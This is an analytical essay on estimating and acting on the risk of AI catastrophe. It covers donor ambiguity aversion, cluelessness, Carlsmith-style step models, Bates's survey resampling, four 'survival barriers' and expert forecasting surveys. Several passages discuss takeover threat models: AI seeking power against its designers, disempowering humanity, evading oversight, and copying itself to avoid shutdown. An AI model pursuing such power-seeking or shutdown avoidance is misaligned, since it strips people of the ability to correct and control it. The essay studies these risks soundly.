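Option A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while option B adds either 0 or 21. Someone who dislikes risk in their own contribution may therefore choose A. But under either option the world has a 50% chance of ending up with 10, and otherwise it ends up with 20 under A or 21 under B, so nobody who cared only about the state of the world would choose A. Someone who values their contribution by its square root would choose A even if B could add 39 instead of 21.

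Ambiguity aversion need not lead to this mistake, but it can lead a group of donors to choose what they all agree is worse. Suppose two donors, Bussaba and Rochana, each bet on one of two urns. The first holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the second holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion. One ball will be drawn from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the first urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the second does the equivalent of saving 10.5.

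If both women dislike ambiguity in what they personally achieve, both choose the first urn. Exactly one of them then wins, which saves 10 lives. If both had chosen the second urn, exactly one would also have won, and the guaranteed gain would have been equivalent to 10.5 lives. If they think the chance of black in the second urn is between 40% and 60%, they choose the first urn whenever they put more than 62% of the weight on the worst case. If they put all the weight on the worst case, they would refuse the second urn even if a win there saved 12 lives.

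Something similar could happen with AI safety. Suppose exactly one of two approaches will work, but nobody has any idea which. Each costs 10 units, and the one that works will save 50. Two donors who consider only the worst case for their own gift will both refuse, since each might lose 10. If both gave, they would together be certain to gain 30. A single donor with 20 units would therefore fund both approaches.

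### What defenders can say

Greaves and colleagues admit that their argument from collective choice isn't conclusive. Someone could hold that benevolence concerns each person's motives and does not guarantee a good result when several people act separately. Ordinary benevolence can fail in this way too, since people who care only about how the world goes can end up with a worse result than necessary if some are more risk-averse than others. Greaves and colleagues reply that those people could avoid the problem by agreeing on how cautious to be, whereas Bussaba and Rochana already share the same attitude, and that attitude causes the loss.

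If donors instead cared about the difference their group makes, Bussaba and Rochana would both choose the second urn. But it is hard to see why the group should include only those two. As the group expands to include everyone, its members come close to caring about the world as a whole.

A donor might also say they prefer nets because they want a meaningful life, and paying for nets has probably saved children, while paying for extinction work has almost certainly changed nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable and don't call it immoral, but they doubt that it makes sense for people who expect to find meaning through benevolence. It seems a fair reason for someone spending their own money but a poor one for a government, whose citizens care more about being safe than about whether officials can take credit.

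It is also hard to decide what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the safeguard is already running and a government could cancel it to save 10 units. Cancelling would gain 9.5 units in the low-risk world and lose 40 in the high-risk one. An official who refused to buy the safeguard because of the worst-case difference should refuse to cancel it for the same reason, so applying the rule to differences favours whatever is already in place.

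### How the causes change places

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy for Rethink Priorities, quantifies several of these attitudes. The scores below give the order of magnitude of the benefit from spending $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and −5 means more than 100,000 units of harm. The units vary between columns, so the scores are best compared down each column.

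| Programme | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to ambiguity about the difference | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to bad outcomes and to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky extinction project | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative extinction project | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

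The risky project ranks first under expected value and last in three of the other columns. It might raise the risk of catastrophe, and strong ambiguity aversion gives that possibility a lot of weight. The conservative project has a smaller expected benefit but is more likely to help and less likely to backfire, so it ranks above bed nets even under strong ambiguity aversion. In this model, ambiguity aversion counts against projects that could do harm, not against extinction work in general.

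Projects do worse in the second column because it counts only the catastrophes that a project actually prevents, and almost any project will probably prevent none. Suppose you would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000, even though a 1% chance has the same expected value. If you were that cautious, you would not give to any of the extinction projects in the model.

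The scores in the last column measure the gain over doing nothing, so even that column seems to penalise ambiguity about how much difference an action makes. It therefore doesn't show what happens when someone dislikes ambiguity about how the world goes, which is the attitude that favours the safeguard.

Many of the inputs are guesses. For the extinction projects in the table, Rethink Priorities assumes that the benefits last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. If they last 100 to 1,000 years instead, the risky project's expected-value score falls from 5 to 3, the same as the score for the hens. Rethink Priorities also considers single donations and doesn't account for diminishing returns or for spreading gifts over time. The results are more useful for showing which attitudes matter than for choosing a charity.

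### When neither gift is better

So far, this section has treated bed nets as the option with known effects. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that we know only their immediate effects. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. By GiveWell's 2018 estimate, the malaria charity achieves something as good as preventing a young child's death for $757 to $3,197, so it looks like the obvious choice.

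But saving children may also increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. Studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population could put more strain on the environment or produce more inventions. Either could change the risk of extinction, and even a tiny change can outweigh the lives saved. At the upper cost estimate, $10,000 spent on nets does as much good as preventing about three deaths. If 10^16 future people count, as in Bostrom's calculation, raising the probability of extinction by 3 in 10 quadrillion would cancel that benefit.

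Mogensen doubts that the evidence supports a precise probability for such effects. He represents a reasonable person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, and thinks the set should include at least one under which the wishes have the higher expected value. Maximality ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher expected value under every probability in the set, so under this rule the donor may choose either charity.

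Mogensen doubts that this strengthens the case for working on extinction directly, because there is little evidence that such work succeeds and nobody can observe its effects over the timescales that matter. A safety project might, for instance, help a company develop dangerous systems sooner. If the set of probability functions includes one under which that harm outweighs the benefit, maximality doesn't favour the project over bed nets, or even over granting wishes. More research may not help either, if it resolves some of the uncertainties but leaves the decisive ones open.

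### Which probabilities belong in the set?

Mogensen concedes that he can't prove the set must be so wide. There is no accepted theory of which probabilities the evidence permits, and he relies largely on intuition. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues against the widest possible sets, partly because they can prevent people from learning from experience. Such sets also conflict with simple comparisons of confidence. You should be more confident of drawing a green ball from an urn that holds only green balls than from one whose contents you know nothing about. But if your set of probabilities for drawing green from the second urn runs from 0 to 1, it includes 1, which would make green certain there too, so the set doesn't support the comparison.

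A narrower set avoids this but needs a boundary, and it is hard to justify one that runs from 45% to 65% rather than from 42% to 66%. Defenders of imprecise beliefs can answer that a single figure such as 55% is even more arbitrary, and that a belief may have vague edges that no formal model captures exactly. Rinard conjectures that no formal representation of belief can be both fully accurate and maximally specific. This defence is reasonable when small changes to the boundary don't affect the decision. It is much weaker here, where the choice between two charities may depend on whether the set includes a shift in extinction risk of a few parts in 10 quadrillion.

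Another way to avoid the problem is to weight each probability in the set and average them, which gives a best guess and restores expected utility. Defenders of using the whole set reply that the weights would be just as arbitrary. Someone forced to name a figure can do so without believing it. Skilled forecasters beat chance with precise probabilities for political events, but they can check those forecasts within months or years, which nobody can do for effects on the distant future.

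Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, instead interprets the same charity example as a case where the donor's credences are fragile. A fragile credence can be a precise best guess that the donor expects to revise substantially after learning or thinking more. If this is right, the uncertainty is a reason to investigate, but a donor who has to choose now can still act on the mean. This fits the expected-utility treatment of second-order uncertainty and avoids having to choose a boundary. It doesn't help someone who still has no best guess after careful thought.

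### Does the view leave too much undecided?

The most obvious objection to Mogensen's conclusion is that it is too hard to believe. If we can't say that malaria nets make the world better overall, we also can't say that a charity with exactly the opposite effects, including the long-term ones, makes it worse. Many people will be surer that we can say so than they are of any premise about imprecise beliefs. Mogensen himself is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports them while taking both the distant future and our ignorance seriously.

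A defender can answer that wanting a clear verdict isn't evidence about the effects of nets. Maximality still forbids some acts, such as walking blindfolded into traffic, because staying on the pavement is safer under every sensible probability.

Some of the permissiveness also comes from comparing only two options. Levi's rule permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability in the set, so it excludes granting wishes if some alternative does better under each probability, even if it is a different alternative each time. For example, if nets do harm by increasing the population, family planning programmes might do more good than granting wishes. Maximality excludes granting wishes only if the same alternative does better under every probability. Mogensen notes that ruling out the wishes by Levi's rule depends on finding alternatives that reliably work and don't have harmful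 side effects of their own.

Donors who can't rank two gifts by their total consequences can still choose for other reasons, such as compassion for people who are alive now. That is a reason to prefer bed nets to wishes, and it doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion. It is a weaker reason to fund extinction work, whose supporters usually appeal to future generations, but an AI catastrophe would also kill people now alive. If $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI, as Kosonen assumes, a $10,000 donation saves 0.8 present lives in expectation when the risk is 0.1%, and 80 when it is 10%. The same money spent on nets prevents the equivalent of about three deaths, so the two gifts do equal good for present people at a risk of about 0.4%. Under expected utility, a donor who thinks 0.1% and 10% equally likely should choose AI safety. A donor who admits every probability between 0.1% and 10%,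 and refuses to weight them, may still choose either.

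## Building an AI risk estimate from uncertain steps

The choice between bed nets and AI safety depended heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, several writers have split the path to one into steps, estimated how likely each step is if the earlier ones happen, and multiplied the results. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) maps such paths as a basis for later calculations, using fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show which combinations of failures lead to an accident.

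The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation in 2021. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. His six steps give about 5%. The last column below shows average answers from a 2022 survey that assumed such AI would be invented, set no deadline and worded some questions differently.

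| Step, given the steps above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Survey, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, goal-directed AI by 2070 | 65% | Assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 97% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 73% |
| Nobody deliberately tells AI to cause a catastrophe | Not a step | 63% |
| Some systems get into a position to do great damage | 65% | 85% |
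| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 57% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **19%** |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his figure to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new numbers for the steps. Small changes could account for the increase, since raising the probability of every step except the last by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the product.

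### Sampling from a spread of answers

The survey comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the risk at 15% and wanted arguments for a very different figure. The 42 respondents came from online forums where AI risk is a common topic, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

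Bates thought that multiplying one best guess per step hides how uncertain each guess is. So a computer picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps, usually combining answers from different people, and multiplied them. It did this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same method in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations even though common estimates suggest there should be many.

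The risk of catastrophe was below 3% in about half of the 5,000 sampled worlds, and 50% or more in about 5%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, a kind of average that gives low results a lot of weight. Bates concluded that people worried about AI systematically overestimate the risk because "means are misleading" when uncertain probabilities are multiplied.

### Why most worlds are safer than the average

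Suppose, in a simpler chain with the same structure, that a catastrophe requires six steps. Each step has a 70% chance of having a probability of 90% and a 30% chance of having a probability of 20%, independently of the other steps.

| Number of unlikely steps | Share of worlds | Risk in those worlds | Contribution to the mean, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 53% | 6.25 |
| One | 30% | 12% | 3.57 |
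| Two | 32% | 2.6% | 0.85 |
| Three or more | 26% | 0.6% or less | 0.12 |

The mean risk is 10.8%, but the median is only 2.6%. A single step with a probability below 25% cuts the risk by more than three quarters, and no other step can make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100%. Most worlds have at least one such step, and the few that have none account for more than half of the mean.

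Bates is therefore right that the typical world may be much safer than the mean suggests. The essay shows how a mean can mislead with the example of a shop that sells no trousers because it makes them for the average person, who has slightly fewer than two legs. In another example, taken from the blogger Scott Alexander, God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that none exist.

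Neither example applies to the safeguard. The trousers fail because they have to fit one particular person. In the alien example, the mean is a number of civilisations, while the puzzle is about the probability of seeing none, which is 50%. For AI, we are averaging a probability, and the safeguard's benefit is proportional to it. In the six-step chain, the safeguard is worth 54 units on average across the worlds. Someone who used the median would value it at 13 units and refuse to pay 20 for it.

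As before, the spread matters if people can learn the true risk. If the safeguard cost 50 units instead of 10, a free study that revealed the true risk would raise the average gain from about 4 units to 28. Bates recommends spending much more on such research, and found that one of the most informative questions was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. This advice is sound and doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

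### Which average?

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 20% probability is odds of 0.25. Bates multiplied the odds from all the sampled worlds, approximated the 5,000th root, and converted the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same worlds was 9.65%. The choice of average determines whether the safeguard is justified, since it is worth 8 units at 1.6% and 48 at 9.65%.

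A commenter on the essay pointed out that Bates's own results rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the sampled worlds, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability.

Another commenter gave the example of a bet that you win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean of these chances is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, it gains $5 on average, but someone who relied on the 9% would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

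Geometric averaging is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's final judgements. Several commenters noted that it has done well in large tests of ways to combine forecasts, but the forecaster they cited recommends the ordinary mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Bates describes the sampled results as worlds we might live in. We live in only one of them, so the ordinary mean is right for this purpose. Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean but accepted that both were defensible, and cared more about the distribution than about either average.

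Sampling the steps did not lower the mean, because the mean of a product of independent steps equals the product of their means. Bates confirmed in reply to a commenter that multiplying the ordinary means of the six answers gave 9.74%, almost the same as the average of the 5,000 worlds. The survey's 19% is higher because the averages in that column are geometric means of odds, which give more weight to answers close to 100%. The fall from 19% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing the averages, not from accounting for uncertainty that earlier estimates had ignored.

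### Mixing different people's answers

The sampling also assumes that a person's answers to different questions are independent. A commenter imagined two experts, Aida, who gives every step a 10% probability, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. If each is equally likely to be right, the mean is 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's probability at random from the two experts, the mean drops to 2.6%, because nearly every sample includes some of Aida's low numbers.

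Real respondents disagree less neatly, but the effect is still large. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers and then averaged the products, the mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.65% after mixing. Bates considered an error of this size tolerable in an estimate already uncertain by a factor of ten, but it matters to anyone who spends on precautions in proportion to the risk.

A few low answers also had a large effect on the estimate. After Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Those low answers may be correct, but the reliability of the 1.6% figure depends on whether a few people thought carefully about them.

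A deeper problem with treating disagreement between people as one person's uncertainty is that the spread of their answers may be larger or smaller than the uncertainty any of them should have. Suppose one respondent thinks survival depends on something like a fair coin toss, while another thinks AI is equally likely to be very easy or very hard to control. Both answer 50%. If everyone were like the second respondent, the survey would show no spread, even though everyone would be deeply unsure how hard AI is to control.

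### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith's chain lists what has to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from what could go right. They describe four barriers, and humanity survives if at least one of them holds:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
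- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity.

The three philosophers consider a period of a few thousand years, and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. The probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier barriers have failed. They work through several points of view:

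| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although each gives every barrier a probability that many people would find reasonable. Someone who gives each barrier a probability between 5% and 25% gets a risk between 32% and 81%.

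Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, the total risk is below 5% only if there is at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will. They doubt that anyone can be so confident, because each barrier has its own difficulty. A ban needs worldwide agreement among rivals who all want the benefits of AI, and oversight has to keep working for thousands of years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

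This approach is useful because it requires sceptics to say how they expect humanity to survive. But it doesn't establish the 5% figure. Someone who gave each barrier a 60% chance of holding would get 2.6%, and the difficulties described for the barriers don't show that 60% is too high.

The calculation also depends on people adjusting the probability for each later barrier to reflect the failure of the earlier ones. Suppose all four barriers are 90% reliable or all four are 10% reliable, with equal probability, perhaps because they all depend on how well governments and companies cooperate. Each barrier on its own has a 50% chance of holding, as the moderate optimist thinks, but the risk that all four fail is 33%, not 6.25%. Once the first barrier has failed, it is much more likely that all four are unreliable, and the chance that the second will hold drops from 50% to 18%. Uncertainty that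 affects every barrier can thus raise the mean risk fivefold without changing the chance that any single barrier, considered on its own, will hold.

### Indifference and missing possibilities

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives a more specific example of barriers failing together. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose a person who knows nothing gives oversight a 50% chance of success and treats methods that need aligned AI as just as likely as methods that don't. If alignment fails, only the methods that don't need it can work, so the chance of successful oversight falls to 25% and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, banning the research, which also fails if the ban has already failed. This raises the risk to 10.4%.

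These figures depend on how one divides the methods. With three kinds that don't need aligned AI and one that does, the same reasoning gives 7.8%. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because Grossi assumes that alignment guarantees the first kind of oversight. If alignment has a 50% chance, that kind of oversight must have at least a 50% chance too, not the 25% he gives it. He is still right that someone who thinks oversight will depend on aligned AI should expect it to do badly in exactly the cases where it is needed.

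He then considers two kinds of uncertainty that the model leaves out. The first, state-space uncertainty, is about whether the list of possibilities is complete. Humanity might survive in some way nobody has thought of, so one could add a fifth barrier for everything else. If that barrier has a 50% chance of holding, the risk falls to 3.1%. But if "everything else" turns out to be four separate barriers with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%. The safeguard is worth buying at 3.1% but not at 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible number, or even range, for the risk, only estimates that depend on assumptions about the unknown barriers.

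An incomplete list of possibilities is not in itself a reason to expect a lower risk, because adding the missing ones can also raise the estimate. The four-barrier model covers destruction by extremely powerful AI, but weaker systems might contribute to a catastrophe in ways that none of the barriers would block. If such routes had a 5% chance of destroying humanity, the moderate optimist's total would rise from 6.25% to 10.9%.

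Option uncertainty is uncertainty about what an action will lead to. Grossi suggests that funding for new reactors dried up after nuclear accidents, which may have left the world with older and less safe ones. A failed attempt to ban AI research could similarly leave people with outdated methods of oversight when powerful AI arrived anyway. Suppose the other three barriers each have a 50% chance of succeeding, but a failed ban would cut the chance of successful oversight to 20%. Without an attempted ban, the risk is 12.5%. Attempting one lowers the risk to 10% if the ban has a 50% chance of succeeding, but raises it to 16% if that chance is only 20%.

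Cappelen and colleagues describe an interaction in the other direction. A safety measure might prevent an AI accident in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city and frightened governments into a ban. Development would then continue until a stronger system destroyed humanity in 2040. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does harm and might not lead to a ban. But a model that treats each barrier as a separate number can't represent either effect, and both matter when choosing a policy.

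### Longer lists give lower numbers

Adding a step that catastrophe requires, such as the failure of another barrier, lowers the estimate. This is correct if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. For example, if two barriers always fail together, the second has a 100% chance of failing once the first has. But people often avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100% because they sound overconfident. If someone divides a step that is 80% likely into five smaller ones and gives each 90%, the estimate for the whole step drops to 59%.

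Listing what survival requires raises the risk estimate instead. If humanity has to get six things right and has an 80% chance at each, it survives only 26% of the time, so the risk is 74%. One of Bates's critics expected a survey built this way to produce much higher but equally unreliable numbers. Bates merged some steps to shorten the chain to four, which made worlds with extremely low risk rarer but hardly changed the headline estimate. That test is useful, but the shorter model still listed only things that had to go wrong.

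Asking for the total directly also helps. Bates's respondents gave an average of 23% when asked for the overall risk, close to the 19% from multiplying their average estimates for each step. This suggests that splitting the risk into steps did not badly distort their beliefs, but it can't show that those beliefs were right.

### From probability to loss

These models end with the probability of one outcome. An expected-harm argument also needs its severity, and AI could cause many different disasters short of extinction. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use a formula from insurance that adds up the losses from separate events:

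X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the average loss is ξ, and the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often losses occur, the expected total is λξt. This last assumption leaves out the covariance between probability and severity.

Frequency and size have to be estimated separately because very different risks can have the same expected loss. A $1 billion accident that happens once a year on average and a $100 billion accident that happens once a century on average both have an expected loss of $1 billion a year. But the standard deviation of annual losses is $1 billion for the frequent accident and $10 billion for the rare one, so an insurer would need far larger reserves to cover the rare one. Multiplying frequency by size works for disasters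 that society survives and can suffer again, but it fits extinction poorly because no further losses can follow.

Anyone using the formula has to know what might go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a procedure for moving events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely it is and what it would cost. The organisers combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result, and commission another story.

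Their model for this is a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had occurred, but insurers could work out which of their customers' buildings and workers would be affected.

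Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst underestimates expected losses by relying on the historical record. If the analyst notices each imagined risk with probability π, the estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ, where λ and ξ now describe the imagined events. For example, if those events would cost $2 billion a year in expectation and the analyst notices a quarter of them, the estimate is $1.5 billion a year too low.

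This measures the error relative to the underwriters' estimates, not the true values. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume they average out to zero. If underwriters tend to exaggerate vivid dangers, adding stories will raise the total without making it more accurate. Adding detail to a story makes its losses easier to estimate but also makes the story less likely, since a bomb on one street corner is much less likely than a bomb somewhere in the country. The underwriters' probabilities must therefore cover whole classes of similar events, and these classes must not overlap, or some losses will be counted twice.

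### What nobody has imagined

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI risk to rolling a die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. The hidden sides might also carry symbols you have never seen, and you could not identify those by calculating the odds of a star.

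The procedure in *Dark Speculation* can reduce the number of unimagined scenarios, but it provides no estimate of the harm from those that remain. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate those they haven't imagined.

Allowing correctly for unimagined dangers does not always strengthen the case for a precaution. Suppose the known routes to catastrophe have a total probability of 1%, and a safeguard that halves this risk is worth 5 units but costs 10. Adding another 1% for unknown routes makes the safeguard break even only if it halves that risk too. A filter against one kind of weapon probably wouldn't, but the ability to shut down a dangerous system quickly might. Unimagined dangers are therefore mainly a reason to prefer general protections over those designed for one scenario.

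*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) expects much of this uncertainty to last, because there is little historical data and laboratory tests may not show how a system will behave elsewhere. It still recommends tracing how particular hazards could lead to harm and estimating how likely each path is and how much harm it would cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, says that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually convey uncertainty by discussing it or describing several scenarios, and seldom put it into an explicit probability model. Such analyses are hard to use for deciding which precautions should come first, where to set a limit on risk, or how to weigh one policy against another.

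Explicit models can help even when nobody trusts the final number. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California between oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies. A model focused the argument on particular assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations ended up supporting the same plan. Carlsmith's six probabilities and the four barriers couldn't do the same for AI, because they don't show how each proposed policy would change each step.

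## Forecasters who disagree about AI catastrophe

Another way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to ask well-informed people for the overall probability, without breaking it into steps. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has done this with several groups since 2022. Two of the groups gave estimates that differed by a factor of 250, and weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap.

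### From the 2022 tournament to the 2026 panel

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters discussed its questions in four stages. About half were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, and the rest were experts on AI and other dangers. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to check the answers, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

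The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more.

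These medians can mislead someone making a decision. Averaging them gives 1.7%, which is too low to justify the safeguard at a price of 10 units. But the quartiles imply that the AI experts' mean was at least 3.8% and the superforecasters' at least 0.35%, so the average of the two means must be above 2%, and the safeguard is worth buying.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagree. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Over that time, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

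Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. They differed more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that one of a broader set of very bad outcomes, including large falls in population or wellbeing, would occur within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

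The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between their forecasts, or about 5%. This weakens the case for delaying a precaution until evidence resolves the disagreement, since even a well-chosen test might leave most of it in place.

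Some of the disagreement comes from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 AI experts, some of whom saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study them.

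The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts repeatedly. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This threshold is lower than extinction, so the answers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The conditional medians below come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the other two rows from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), both by the Forecasting Research Institute.

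| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

With the figures for 2100, the safeguard breaks even under slow progress and is worth 50 units under rapid progress. But the fivefold difference does not measure what slowing AI down would achieve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains the problem using an election example. A forecaster might expect a weak economy if the Democrats win because a weak economy would help them win. Similarly, rapid AI progress might be more likely in a world where governments and companies already take safety less seriously.

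A table of medians also leaves out how unsure each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variance in the panel's forecasts, and individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for the other half. If the same holds for catastrophe, the spread of best guesses reflects only about half the variance.

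Agreement among forecasts can also be misleading. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) prompted 241 AI models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably repeat published estimates, so a policymaker should not count them as 241 independent opinions.

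### The September 2026 dispute

These surveys attracted much less attention than a post by Hubinger, who wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. That figure was more than five times the panel's 2% estimate for a less extreme event with a later deadline. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered current risks low and was talking about future AI without proper safeguards. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential early paper on AI safety, also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

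Critics objected more to putting a probability on AI catastrophe than to worrying about it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a probability from a senior researcher sounds like an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Shendruk added that the median of many baseless numbers is also baseless, and that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud using fake videos. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, noted that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, put the risk at 10 to 20% but called all such estimates wild guesses.

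In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford asks what forecasts of AI catastrophe are for. He recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, dealt with vague predictions by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. That method is not much use if the event is everyone's death. Harford also describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have told the company that people would want laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. He doubts that exchanging estimates of p(doom) is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI or preventing a catastrophe.

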